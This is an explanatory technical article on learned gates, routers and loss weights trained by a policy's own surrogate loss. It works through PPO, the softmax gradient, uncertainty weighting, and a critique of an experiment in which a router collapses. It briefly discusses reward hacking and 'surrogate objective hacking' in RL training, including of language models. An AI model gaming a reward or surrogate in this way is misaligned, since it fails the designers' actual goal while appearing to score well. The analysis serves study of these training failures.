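# Learned selectors that optimise a proxy: gates and attention trained by the policy's own loss

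## Policies, surrogate losses and learned selectors

A learned selector is a part of a neural network that sets how much each of several other learned parts counts. For example, a program learning to land a simulated spacecraft might make two estimates of how good each engine burst was. The short-sighted estimate counts little beyond the fuel just spent, while the long-sighted one also counts the landing some seconds later. The two often disagree. A small network takes the craft's position and speed as input and gives each estimate a weight, and the program learns from the weighted mixture. *Representation over Routing* (Sun, 2026) examines an agent of this kind with four estimates.

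Engineers call such parts gates, routers or attention layers, depending on where they sit. A selector chooses among its components, which may be value estimates (as in the spacecraft), whole expert networks, sub-policies that each control the agent for a while, or pieces of the input. In all these cases training produces the selection rule, so the rule depends on which quantity the training improves.

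### Return, discount factor and advantage

The spacecraft program is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward). Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policies discussed here are partly random. A neural network computes $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

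The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. Usually it is a discounted sum,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds about 8.2 to the return if $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 1.2 if it is 0.9, and next to nothing if it is 0.5. There is a handy rule of thumb in Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*: discounting amounts to dropping effects that lie much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. That gives a horizon of roughly 2 steps at 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

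Neither extreme of the discount factor $\gamma$ is much use. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a short corridor of cells and a single reward at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent prefers to move towards the goal only when it is in the cell next to it, since no other move earns an immediate reward. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, because it can still reach the goal eventually after stepping either way. A value of 0.9 favours the shortest path.

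Designers choose $\gamma$ partly to express the goal and partly to make training easier, and the value that best expresses the goal may not be the one that trains best. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) point out in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that lower discount factors often give better results, especially early in learning, even on problems where the designer clearly wants long-sightedness. But too low a factor can leave the policy badly short-sighted. This makes it attractive to keep several discount factors and have a selector choose among them. The external objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve, measured outside the network. For the spacecraft, this is a safe landing, or the return that the craft collects in its environment.

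To judge a single action, the agent needs more than the return of one lucky or unlucky attempt. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its policy. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is positive when an action beats the policy's average in that state and negative when it falls short. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage is always zero.

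The discount factor $\gamma$ can change the sign of an action's advantage even when the action and its consequences stay the same. Suppose that braking loses the spacecraft 1 point for fuel now but secures a landing worth 10 points 20 steps later, that coasting earns nothing, and that the current policy brakes half the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, braking is worth about 7.2 and the policy's average is about 3.6, so braking has an advantage of about $+3.6$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the landing adds almost nothing to the value of braking, so braking is worth about $-1$, the average is about $-0.5$, and the advantage is about $-0.5$.

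In practice the agent does not know its advantages and has to estimate them. It learns a value estimate alongside the policy and compares that estimate with what happens next. The simplest version uses one step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the value estimate was 5 before the action, the reward was 1, the estimate afterwards is 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then $\delta_t = 1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$, and things went somewhat better than expected. Generalized advantage estimation, the method named in the 2015 paper's title, adds up many such terms with weights that shrink at a rate set by a second number, $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantage estimates less noisy but more dependent on the value estimate being right. An agent with several discount factors typically has one value output, called a head, for each, all on top of a shared network. Each head yields its own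 advantage estimate, written $\hat{A}$.

### Why training uses a surrogate

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers written together as $\theta$. Training by gradient starts from a quantity that the designer wants to make smaller (a loss) or larger (an objective). Software computes the gradient, which lists how fast that quantity would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training procedure then moves the parameters a little in the direction that improves the quantity, and repeats. It adjusts every parameter on which the quantity depends, regardless of what the designer intended that parameter to do.

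For a policy the obvious quantity is the expected return. Unfortunately the software cannot compute how the return changes with $\theta$ by working backwards through the environment, because the rules by which the environment responds are usually unknown. A result called the policy gradient theorem gets around this. It expresses the gradient of the expected return as an average, over the agent's own experience, of

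$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The advantage that multiplies it determines whether the update goes in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Programmers then give the software an expression whose gradient equals this average. The expression's gradient is correct at the current policy, but its value is not the return. Such an expression is called a surrogate, a quantity that training optimises in place of the external objective.

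How good a stand-in it is depends on how far the policy moves. The clearest account is in Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, who begin from an exact identity. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy. Then for an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, A_\pi(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. So the gain from switching is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. But we can't know $\rho_{\pi'}$ before running the new policy, so the surrogate uses the old policy's visits, $\rho_\pi$, instead.

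At the old policy the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same slope. A small enough step that improves one therefore improves the other, but this gives no guidance on how small the step must be. Schulman, Levine and their co-authors go on to prove that the true return is at least the surrogate minus a penalty,

$$\eta(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

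where $L_\pi(\pi')$ is the surrogate, $\alpha$ is the largest change in action probabilities in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage. The penalty is harsh for far-sighted agents: at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\epsilon\alpha^2$ is nearly 40,000. Steps that respected it would be tiny, so the practical algorithm drops the penalty and puts a limit on how far the policy may move in each update (the trust region). Beyond that neighbourhood the approximation gets worse, and optimisation starts to "stray away" from the objective of interest, in the words of *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020). The same reasoning carries over to language models, where *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again treats the surrogate as an approximation that holds near the old policy.

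The guarantee assumes exact advantages for the old policy. These advantages are fixed before the update begins, and the update changes only the action probabilities.

### The PPO objective

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a simpler way of keeping the steps small. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps and computes an advantage estimate for each action it took. It then makes several passes over this same batch of experience, adjusting $\theta$ as it goes, before collecting a fresh batch with the updated policy. The quantity it increases during those passes is

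$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(u_t\,\hat{A}_t,\; \bar{u}_t\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ stands for the average over the batch. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ collected the batch, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy with the current parameters $\theta$. The ratio $u_t$ equals 1 before the first update and is the action's probability under $\pi_{\text{new}}$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The objective rises as the action becomes more likely if the advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ is positive, and as the action becomes less likely if $\hat{A}_t$ is negative. The designer picks the margin $\epsilon$, for example $\epsilon = 0.2$. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in the penalty above. The clipped ratio $\bar{u}_t$ is $u_t$ limited to the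 interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$, with any value outside the interval replaced by the nearer endpoint.

In the spacecraft example, the policy brakes with probability 0.5. If the advantage of braking is $+3.6$, raising that probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6 and the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the clipped term is flat, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. With the short-sighted advantage of $-0.5$, the sample pushes the probability down instead, and stops at 0.4. Other samples in the batch can also move a probability in the wrong direction, for example down to 0.3 for an action with a positive advantage. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so the minimum in the formula selects it and the sample keeps pushing the probability back up.

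When the policy and the value estimate share a network, the full objective also has a term for the accuracy of the value estimate, and often a small bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which encourages exploration. Programmers usually minimise a loss instead of maximising the objective, so the policy's loss is the policy part of this objective with its sign reversed. PPO is also used well beyond simulated spacecraft. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same clipped formula, and according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, policy-gradient algorithms of this family train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

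### Softmax, entropy and the stop-gradient

A selector has to turn its input into weights. The common way is to compute a score $z_i$ for each of $K$ components and pass the scores through a function called softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The softmax weights are all positive and add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. With two components and equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one score is higher by 1, its component gets 0.73, and if it is higher by 5, its component gets more than 0.99. A weight can be so close to zero that its component has no practical effect. Since softmax is smooth, small changes in the scores produce small changes in the weights, and gradient training can adjust a selector like any other part of a network.

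Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread:

$$H(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log w_i.$$

The entropy of the selector's weights is largest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ components have equal weight, and it approaches zero as one component's weight approaches 1. For two components, the maximum is about 0.69. A logit gap of 1 between them lowers the entropy to 0.58, and a gap of 5 lowers it to about 0.04. The exploration bonus in PPO is also an entropy, but it is computed over the policy's action probabilities, so it does not directly keep a selector's weights spread out.

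The last tool is the stop-gradient, or detaching, which controls where gradients go by treating a quantity as a constant. *Flexible and Efficient Surrogate Gradient Modeling with Forward Gradient Injection* (2024) defines it as an operation that returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. In PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, the command is `detach()`. For example, at $x = 3$, $x \cdot x$ has value 9 and derivative 6. If one of the two factors is detached, the value is still 9, but the derivative drops to 3 because only the other factor can vary. The tutorial in *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) stresses that expressions with the same value can therefore train a network quite differently.

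Stop-gradients are routine in reinforcement learning. Murphy's pseudocode for agents that learn a policy and a value estimate together applies one to the advantages. Without it, the gradient of the policy's loss would flow into the value estimate and shift it in whatever direction lowered that loss, whether or not that made it more accurate. The theory treats the advantages as fixed measurements of the old policy, and detaching them keeps them fixed.

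A selector over advantages complicates the arrangement because the number that multiplies the ratio becomes a mixture, $w_1\hat{A}_{\text{short}} + w_2\hat{A}_{\text{long}}$. In the spacecraft example, where the two estimates are $-0.5$ and $+3.6$, equal weights give about 1.5, and weights of 0.27 and 0.73 give about 2.5. Each estimate may be a constant, but the weights depend on the selector's parameters. If the designer detaches the weights too, the policy's loss cannot train the selector, so it needs another training signal. If the designer leaves them attached, the update that adjusts the policy also adjusts the selector.

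A similar worry about rewards written by designers is already familiar. Reward hacking means scoring well on the specified reward while failing at what the designers meant the reward to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Even when the reward is sound, the surrogate can differ from the external objective, and changing a selector's weights can change the surrogate. A selector trained by the policy's loss might learn which estimate is the better guide in each state, or it might learn only which weights make the surrogate larger.

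## How a shared loss trains a selector

Suppose a selector mixes $K$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_K$, such as the advantage estimates from several value heads, into one number $\bar{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The weights $w_i$ come from a softmax over logits $z_i$, and the selector's parameters affect $\bar{x}$ only through those logits. The effect of training on the selector therefore depends on how $\bar{x}$ changes with each logit.

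Raising logit $j$ raises $w_j$ and lowers every other weight, since the weights must still add up to 1. Differentiating the softmax gives $w_j(1-w_j)$ for the change in $w_j$ and $-w_i w_j$ for the change in any other weight $w_i$. Multiplying each change by its $x_i$ and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}}{\partial z_j} = w_j x_j - w_j \sum_i w_i x_i = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}).$$

Training that increases $\bar{x}$ therefore raises the logit of every component whose number is above the current mixture and lowers the others. The formula doesn't account for whether $x_j$ is accurate or a good guide to the external objective. The gradient is also scaled by $w_j$, so a component with a weight of 0.001 gets almost no gradient even if its number is by far the largest. A selector that has moved away from a component therefore returns to it slowly.

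### An advantage that changes sign

Suppose an action has a short-horizon advantage of $+0.2$ and a long-horizon advantage of $-3.0$, perhaps because it saves a little fuel but leads to a crash. With equal weights the mixture is $-1.4$, so the policy's update makes the action less likely. The gradient for the short head's logit is $0.5 \times (0.2 + 1.4) = +0.8$, and the gradient for the long head's is $0.5 \times (-3.0 + 1.4) = -0.8$.

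If each training step moved the logits by exactly these gradients, the short head's weight would go from 0.5 to 0.83, then 0.92, then 0.95. The mixture would go from $-1.4$ to $-0.34$, then $-0.04$, then $+0.04$, and would be $+0.2$ with full weight on the short head. Once the mixture is positive, the update makes the action more likely, although the action still leads to the same crash and neither advantage estimate has changed.

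Sun derives this gradient for a selector inside PPO, where it is multiplied by the probability ratio $u_t$. Sun calls the resulting failure "surrogate objective hacking". PPO's clipping does not prevent this failure. For an action with a positive mixed advantage $\bar{A}$ and a ratio above 1.2, the clipped term is $1.2\,\bar{A}$. This term no longer pushes the action's probability up, but it still depends on $\bar{A}$, so the selector still receives a gradient.

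However, the example follows only one action, and other actions in the same state can cancel its effect. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between this action and one other. Advantages average to zero over the policy's choices, so the other action must have advantages of $-0.2$ and $+3.0$. Its mixture is $+1.4$ and its logit gradients are $-0.8$ and $+0.8$, the reverse of the first action's. If the selector sees only the state, the same weights apply to both actions and the two gradients cancel. With exact advantages, an unchanged policy and enough samples of every action, changing the selector's weights does not improve the loss.

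Real training rarely meets those conditions. A simulated spacecraft almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so a batch usually contains one action per state. A flexible selector can then learn to pick whichever head happened to give the larger number in that state.

Errors in the value estimates can also bias the selector. If one head's values are all too low by 2, and the agent compares them with the full returns it observed, then every advantage from that head is too high by 2, which pushes the selector towards that head in every state. Early in training, this kind of error could easily favour a short horizon. Value heads commonly start near zero, so if most early attempts end in a crash, a long-horizon head overestimates returns the most and gives the most negative advantages. In a task with mostly positive rewards, the error favours the long horizon instead.

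Even exact advantages stop cancelling once the policy has moved. In the two-action example, the first update under equal weights makes the crash-prone action less likely. When its ratio reaches 0.8 and the other action's reaches 1.2, the average gradient is $-0.16$ on the short head's logit and $+0.16$ on the long head's. The selector moves in the sensible direction here, but only because the long head's advantages are larger. As Sun points out, advantages at different discount factors have no common scale. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, a value estimate can reach $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is $2R_{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $1000R_{\max}$ at $\gamma = 0.999$.

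### Weights that covary with the advantage

There is a general identity behind these cases. For any weight $w$ and advantage $A$ that vary over a batch,

$$\mathbb{E}[wA] = \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[A] + \operatorname{Cov}(w, A).$$

The covariance is positive when the weight tends to be high where the advantage is high. Suppose half the samples have an advantage of $+2$ and half have $-2$. With a weight of 1 everywhere, the average of $wA$ is 0. If the weight is 1.5 on the good samples and 0.5 on the bad ones, the average weight is still 1, but the average of $wA$ rises to 1. The advantages are unchanged, so the whole increase comes from the covariance. In a mixture of several heads, each head contributes a covariance between its weight and its advantage.

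A selector needs information to produce that covariance. It can get this information from the state, if some states reliably coincide with high estimates from a particular head, or from the action or the advantages themselves, if it receives them as inputs. In Sun's formula, the weights are a function of the state, but the text also describes a softmax over the raw advantages, which would let the weights depend directly on each sample's advantages.

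Sun's program, like many PPO programs, normalises the advantage over a batch, in this case the mixed advantage, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. How much protection this gives depends on whether gradients pass through the mean and standard deviation. If the program detaches them, normalising only rescales the selector's gradient. If gradients pass through, the average advantage stays at zero whatever the weights are, so the selector cannot raise the surrogate until the policy moves. After that, ignoring clipping, the surrogate equals the covariance between the ratio $u_t$ and the normalised advantage. The selector can then raise it by putting more weight on heads that give high scores to actions the policy has already made more likely.

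Experiments provide evidence that correlated weights do damage in large models. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They multiplied the learning signal by 1.2, 2 or 3 for tokens (pieces of words) that the model had given a probability below 0.1. Such a weight adds a covariance term to the objective. They tracked the mismatch between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software give the same tokens, a common sign of unstable training. Even the factor of 1.2 made the mismatch grow abnormally, larger factors made it grow faster, and the model's performance fell and did not recover. Lowering the weight of improbable tokens also made the mismatch grow.

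Dong and colleagues also drew each token's weight independently from a bell curve around 1. These weights did not covary with the rest of the objective, and the abnormal growth did not appear, so variation in the weights is not enough to cause it. The researchers chose all the weights in the experiment by hand, so it shows what correlated weights can do to a model, but not whether a learned selector would find them.

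Some language-model training methods learn the weights on the learning signal. In *λ-GRPO* (2025), a softmax distributes weight over several responses to the same prompt, and one learnable number, $\lambda$, controls the distribution. The paper derives the gradient of the training objective with respect to $\lambda$. This gradient is a covariance between how strongly $\lambda$ raises a response's score and how much the response contributes to the objective. Training a single number shared by all responses gives far less room to exploit coincidences than training a network that sets separate weights in every state.

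### Learning signal and computation

All the selectors so far in this section are gates on the learning signal. They weight the advantages, rewards or losses that the agent learns from, so changing their weights changes the measure of success. A gate on the computation instead weights the outputs or inputs that the agent uses to compute its action. Changing its weights changes the action probabilities, but the result is still measured with the same loss.

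The gradients of both gates have the same form. Let the components produce vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and let the gate combine them into $y = \sum_i w_i v_i$, from which the rest of the network computes its output and the loss $L$. Write $g = \partial L / \partial y$ for the direction in which $y$ would have to move to make the loss worse. Changing the weight of component $j$ changes the loss at the rate $b_j = g \cdot v_j$. Putting $b_j$ in place of $x_j$ in the softmax formula gives

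$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = w_j\,(b_j - \bar{b}), \qquad \bar{b} = \sum_i w_i b_i.$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this result for the attention layers of language models. Because training lowers the loss, it raises the logits of components with a below-average $b_j$, which are those that help more than average. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) proves that this update is the same as a policy gradient with advantages, as if the attention layer were a small policy choosing among its inputs.

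This gate compares effects on a loss that it cannot redefine, whereas the gate on the learning signal compares the advantages themselves. In PPO, the advantages stay fixed and this gate changes only the action probabilities, so it can lower the loss only by changing what the agent does. Clipping therefore limits this gate too. When a sample's probability ratio reaches the flat part of the objective, the gate receives no gradient from that sample.

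A gate on the computation typically commits too early, because the components are usually learning at the same time. With a learning rate $\eta$, one step changes component $j$ by $-\eta\, w_j\, g$, so at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first component changes nine times as much as the second. If the first starts out slightly more useful, the gate gives it more weight, so it learns faster and becomes more useful still. The second component gets less training, though it might have become the better one with an equal share. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes this loop as a cause of module collapse, where a router ends up sending everything to one or two modules.

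Each step of the loop lowers the loss. When a component is used mainly by one input, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the component's update lowers that input's loss by about $\eta w^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$, so the gains are largest where the weight is already high. They regard the loop mainly as a useful way for components to specialise. They also report that attention often settles early in training while the components continue to improve. In their small sequence-prediction task, ordinary training reached similar solutions to a schedule with faster learning for the components, but took longer. Early commitment is therefore harmful only when the component favoured early is the wrong one, and this can't be detected from the loss while the alternative remains untrained.

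### Learned loss weights

The simplest gate on the learning signal takes no state as input. For example, a network that learns several tasks from the same images has a loss $L_i$ for each task, and the designer might let training choose the weights $w_i$ in the total loss $\sum_i w_i L_i$. The derivative of this total with respect to $w_i$ is $L_i$. Since these losses are positive, minimising the total pushes every weight down to zero. If two losses are 4 and 1 and both weights start at 1, halving the weights cuts the total from 5 to 2.5 without improving any prediction. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, note that weights learned this way "quickly converge to zero".

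Forcing the weights to add up to 1 stops them from all going to zero, but the total is then lowest when all the weight is on the smallest loss. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, with a main task that has noisy labels, a helpful extra task with cleaner labels and a misleading extra task. When they trained the task weights on the same data as the network, the procedure reduced to learning a single task and generalised badly. When they trained the weights on a separate set of examples instead, the procedure learned to use the helpful task and ignore the misleading one.

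Kendall and colleagues' remedy is to make low weights expensive. They treat each task's labels as noisy, with a noise level $\sigma$ that the network learns, and derive the loss

$$\frac{L}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

for each task. Increasing $\sigma$ lowers the task's weight, $1/(2\sigma^2)$, but raises $\log\sigma$. The derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is $-L/\sigma^3 + 1/\sigma$, which is zero at $\sigma^2 = L$. A task with a loss of 4 therefore gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2.

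Substituting $\sigma^2 = L$ turns the expression into $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \log L$. Once $\sigma$ has settled at this value, only a fall in the task's own loss can lower the total, so the $\log\sigma$ term removes the shortcut of simply raising $\sigma$. When Kendall and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes and estimate depth, the learned weights gave an average depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for their best hand-set weights.

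Later work has found limits to the method. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that the weights reflect the network's capacity and how much data it has seen, as well as noise in the labels. It also proves that the optimal weights cancel any rescaling of a task's loss, so measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres makes no difference. This invariance is a strength that a softmax over raw advantages lacks.

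Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, found that learned weights adapt slowly, taking about 100 of 400 training epochs (passes through the data) to recover from a poor starting value. The team therefore also computed the optimal weights directly, as the inverse of each loss, with a stop-gradient on the weights. Without the stop-gradient, each term would be $L/L = 1$ and the network would learn nothing.

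Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that, on street scenes with a small network, uncertainty weighting did on average 9% worse than separate networks, while equal weights did 60% worse. On 40 tasks about faces, however, uncertainty weighting had a slightly higher error than equal weights (9.26% against 9.00%). The training losses of most of these tasks fell nearly to zero, and much of the weight went to a few tasks. On one of them, recognising baldness, the test loss was lowest at epoch 5 and then rose. The task had a high weight because its training loss was low, even though the network was overfitting it. The choice of weighting method mattered less in larger networks.

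Navon and colleagues' results for recognising bird species show a similar weakness. The extra tasks were predicting attributes such as bill shape, and the table gives the percentage of species identified correctly.

| Labelled images per species | Species task alone | Equal weights | Uncertainty weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Full training set | 75.2 | 70.2 | 74.7 |

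Uncertainty weighting performed about the same as training on the species task alone in every row. It therefore did better than equal weights when the extra tasks hurt, and worse when they helped. The rule responds to the size of each loss, which is a poor indicator of whether learning one task helps with another.

If a loss can reach zero, its weight can also grow without limit, because $\sigma^2 = L$ at the optimum. Lee and March (2026), in *PISCES*, tried the method on a network that reconstructs solar wind measurements. Several of their loss terms penalise changes from one minute to the next, so a flat reconstruction makes these terms zero. They found fixed weights more stable. The $\log\sigma$ term can also make the total loss negative, and *Dynamic Restrained Uncertainty Weighting Loss for Multitask Learning of Vocal Expression* (2022) describes a revised term that keeps it positive.

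The opposite failure is to abandon a task. A task with a high loss gets a low weight, so the shared network does less to improve it and its loss stays high. *CITYMPC* (2026), a benchmark for models of radio signals in cities, excludes runs in which this happened, which it identifies by a learned $\sigma$ for one task that ended above 0.001. In runs that converged, that $\sigma$ fell to about 0.0001. A tenfold difference in $\sigma$ is a hundredfold difference in weight. The $\log\sigma$ term removes the incentive to give every task zero weight, but it doesn't stop a low weight from reinforcing an early failure.

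### When a shared loss is harmless

A shared loss is harmless when changes to the selector can raise the surrogate only if they also raise the external objective. Whether this holds depends mostly on the selector's position. Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters and $\phi$ denotes the selector's.

With a gate on the learning signal, the weights play no part when the agent acts, so the return depends only on $\theta$ and changing $\phi$ alone cannot change it. The condition therefore holds only if changing $\phi$ alone cannot raise the surrogate, for example because the designer has detached the weights. Training on a shared loss may still happen to produce weights from which the policy later learns well, but nothing in the gradient favours such weights.

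Uncertainty weighting comes close to meeting the condition. Adjusting $\sigma$ can lower the total loss, but only to a floor set by the task losses. The method does not transfer directly to a policy's loss, because that loss can be negative. When $L$ is negative, shrinking $\sigma$ toward zero lowers $L/(2\sigma^2) + \log\sigma$ without limit, even if the policy does not improve.

When a gate acts on the computation, its parameters $\phi$ are part of the policy. So if the advantages are accurate, a small enough gate update that raises the surrogate also raises the return, as with any other policy parameter. But even if every update improves the return, the gate can still settle on one component when another would have become better with more training.

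## Choosing among time horizons in policy-gradient training

In the experiment behind the formula for the router's gradient, Sun trained a PPO agent on LunarLander-v2, a standard simulation in which a craft must settle on a pad using three engines. The agent receives small rewards for approaching the pad slowly and upright, and small penalties for burning fuel. At the end it gains 100 points for coming to rest or loses 100 for crashing. By convention, a return of 200 counts as solving the task. Sun chose this task because the small immediate rewards and the final outcome can favour different actions, and because the failures are easy to see on screen.

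The agent had four value heads, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and a router mixed their advantages into the number the policy learned from. According to the model files that Sun released, the policy network takes eight numbers describing the craft, passes them through two layers of 64 units and produces a score for each of four actions. The router is not part of this network, so it only gates the learning signal during training and has no role in flying the craft afterwards.

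### Four heads on different scales

If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$, the limit on value estimates is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ for an endless episode. For an episode of $H$ steps, the limit is lower, at $R_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives both limits for the four heads and shows how much a 100-point penalty for a crash 200 steps away lowers each head's value.

| Discount factor | Largest value, endless episode | Largest value, 300 steps | Crash 200 steps away |
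|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2R_{\max}$ | $2R_{\max}$ | 0 |
| 0.9 | $10R_{\max}$ | $10R_{\max}$ | 0 |
| 0.99 | $100R_{\max}$ | $95R_{\max}$ | −13 |
| 0.999 | $1000R_{\max}$ | $259R_{\max}$ | −82 |

These are upper limits on values, and as Sun notes, they do not make the long-horizon advantage larger on every sample. The advantages probably differ much less than the table suggests. In generalized advantage estimation, each one-step error's weight is $\gamma\lambda$ times the previous one's. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the weights add up to 1.9 for the shortest head and 19.6 for the longest. If the one-step errors were equally large, the longest head's advantages could be about ten times as large as the shortest head's, instead of 500 times.

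Even a tenfold gap would affect the router, and the effect depends on the sign of the advantages. The softmax gradient favours the head with the largest signed advantage. This is usually the 0.999 head when all four advantages are positive, because its advantages are largest in magnitude, and the 0.5 head when all four are negative, because its advantage is closest to zero. A router that could distinguish the two cases would therefore amplify positive advantages and shrink negative ones.

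### The router trained by the policy's loss

Sun first let the policy's loss train the router, and repeated the run with five random seeds. Besides the return and the entropy of the router's weights, Sun recorded a measure called HackRate,

$$\text{HackRate} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(\arg\max_i w_i = \arg\max_i \hat{A}_i\big)\Big].$$

This is the share of samples on which the head with the largest weight also has the largest advantage. With four heads, a router that picked at random would score 1/4.

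HackRate rose well above 1/4 early in training. Soon afterwards the entropy, which can be at most $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, fell almost to zero across the seeds. The return stayed poor and unstable, and the agent never learned to land. Sun interprets this as the router first favouring the horizons with the best-looking numbers and then settling on a fixed choice, but does not claim that HackRate stays high throughout.

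The experiment clearly shows that this agent fails and that its router stops mixing. The evidence that the router chases the largest advantage is weaker, mainly because 1/4 is the wrong baseline for a router that favours one head. If the four advantages always agree in sign and differ only in scale, the 0.999 head has the largest advantage on every positive sample and the 0.5 head has the largest on every negative one. With about half the samples positive, a router stuck on either of these heads would have a HackRate of about 1/2 without responding to the advantages. A better baseline would be the HackRate after shuffling the router's weights among the samples in a batch. Only the excess over that baseline would show that the router tracks individual advantages.

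The entropy is similarly ambiguous, because a router with low entropy could still favour different heads in different states. HackRate did not stay high, which suggests that the router no longer followed the largest advantage and fits a collapse onto a single head. Sun's three plots show the return, HackRate and entropy, but not which head the router favoured.

The explanation for the poor return depends on which head the router settled on. In an online discussion of the paper, Sun says that an agent whose policy learns only at $\gamma = 0.5$ also fails, falling back into hovering. If the router settled on the 0.5 head, the agent might have failed simply because it had a bad horizon from then on. If it settled on the 0.999 head, the agent would then have had the same learning signal as in Sun's proposed remedy, so the damage must have happened earlier.

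A gap between the surrogate and the return doesn't show that the router is at fault either, because PPO agents without a router can also stall. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these plateaus to sample-based estimates of the loss, which eventually become a poor guide to the true objective. Sun's experiment would need an otherwise identical agent with fixed, equal weights to show how much of the failure comes from learning the weights.

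### What normalisation does to the gradient

The mechanism also has a problem, because Sun derives the router's gradient from the raw mixture of advantages, while the policy learns from the normalised mixture.

Write $\bar{A}_t$ for the mixed advantage on sample $t$, and $m$ and $\sigma$ for its mean and standard deviation over the $N$ samples in the batch. The policy learns from $\tilde{A}_t = (\bar{A}_t - m)/\sigma$, so without clipping the surrogate is

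$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t u_t\,\tilde{A}_t.$$

Before the first update on a batch, every ratio $u_t$ is 1, so the surrogate equals the average of $\tilde{A}_t$, which is zero regardless of the router's weights. The router may still get a gradient, depending on how the program treats $m$ and $\sigma$.

If the program treats them as constants, the gradient for the router's parameters $\phi$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_t u_t\,\frac{\partial \bar{A}_t}{\partial \phi}.$$

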